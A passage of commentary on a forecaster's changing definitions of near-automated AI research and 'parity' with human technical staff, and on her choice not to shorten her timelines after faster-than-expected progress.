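She also defined the milestone slightly differently each time. In January, she counted AI research as nearly automated if firing all the technical staff at the leading company would slow its progress by less than 25%. In March, she described it as AI handling all the ideas and their implementation, with no humans needed. By August, on Planned Obsolescence, she was using "parity", the point at which the leading company would do better to fire its human technical staff than to give up its AI agents.

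She says the January and August milestones would probably arrive at similar times, and that her forecasts are too imprecise for the difference to matter. Still, the company could reach parity while being far from able to do without its staff. This would happen if the staff and the AI agents were both indispensable, but losing the agents would do slightly more damage than losing the staff.

At the 30% to 50% faster pace she found in August, a milestone ten years away would arrive in about seven or eight years. She declined to make this mechanical adjustment, citing the bias in her choice of tasks and the fact that people she respected had told her in January that her forecasts were probably too bullish. The second reason is weak, because once AI had beaten those forecasts, the people who had called them too bullish needed to revise their views more than she did.
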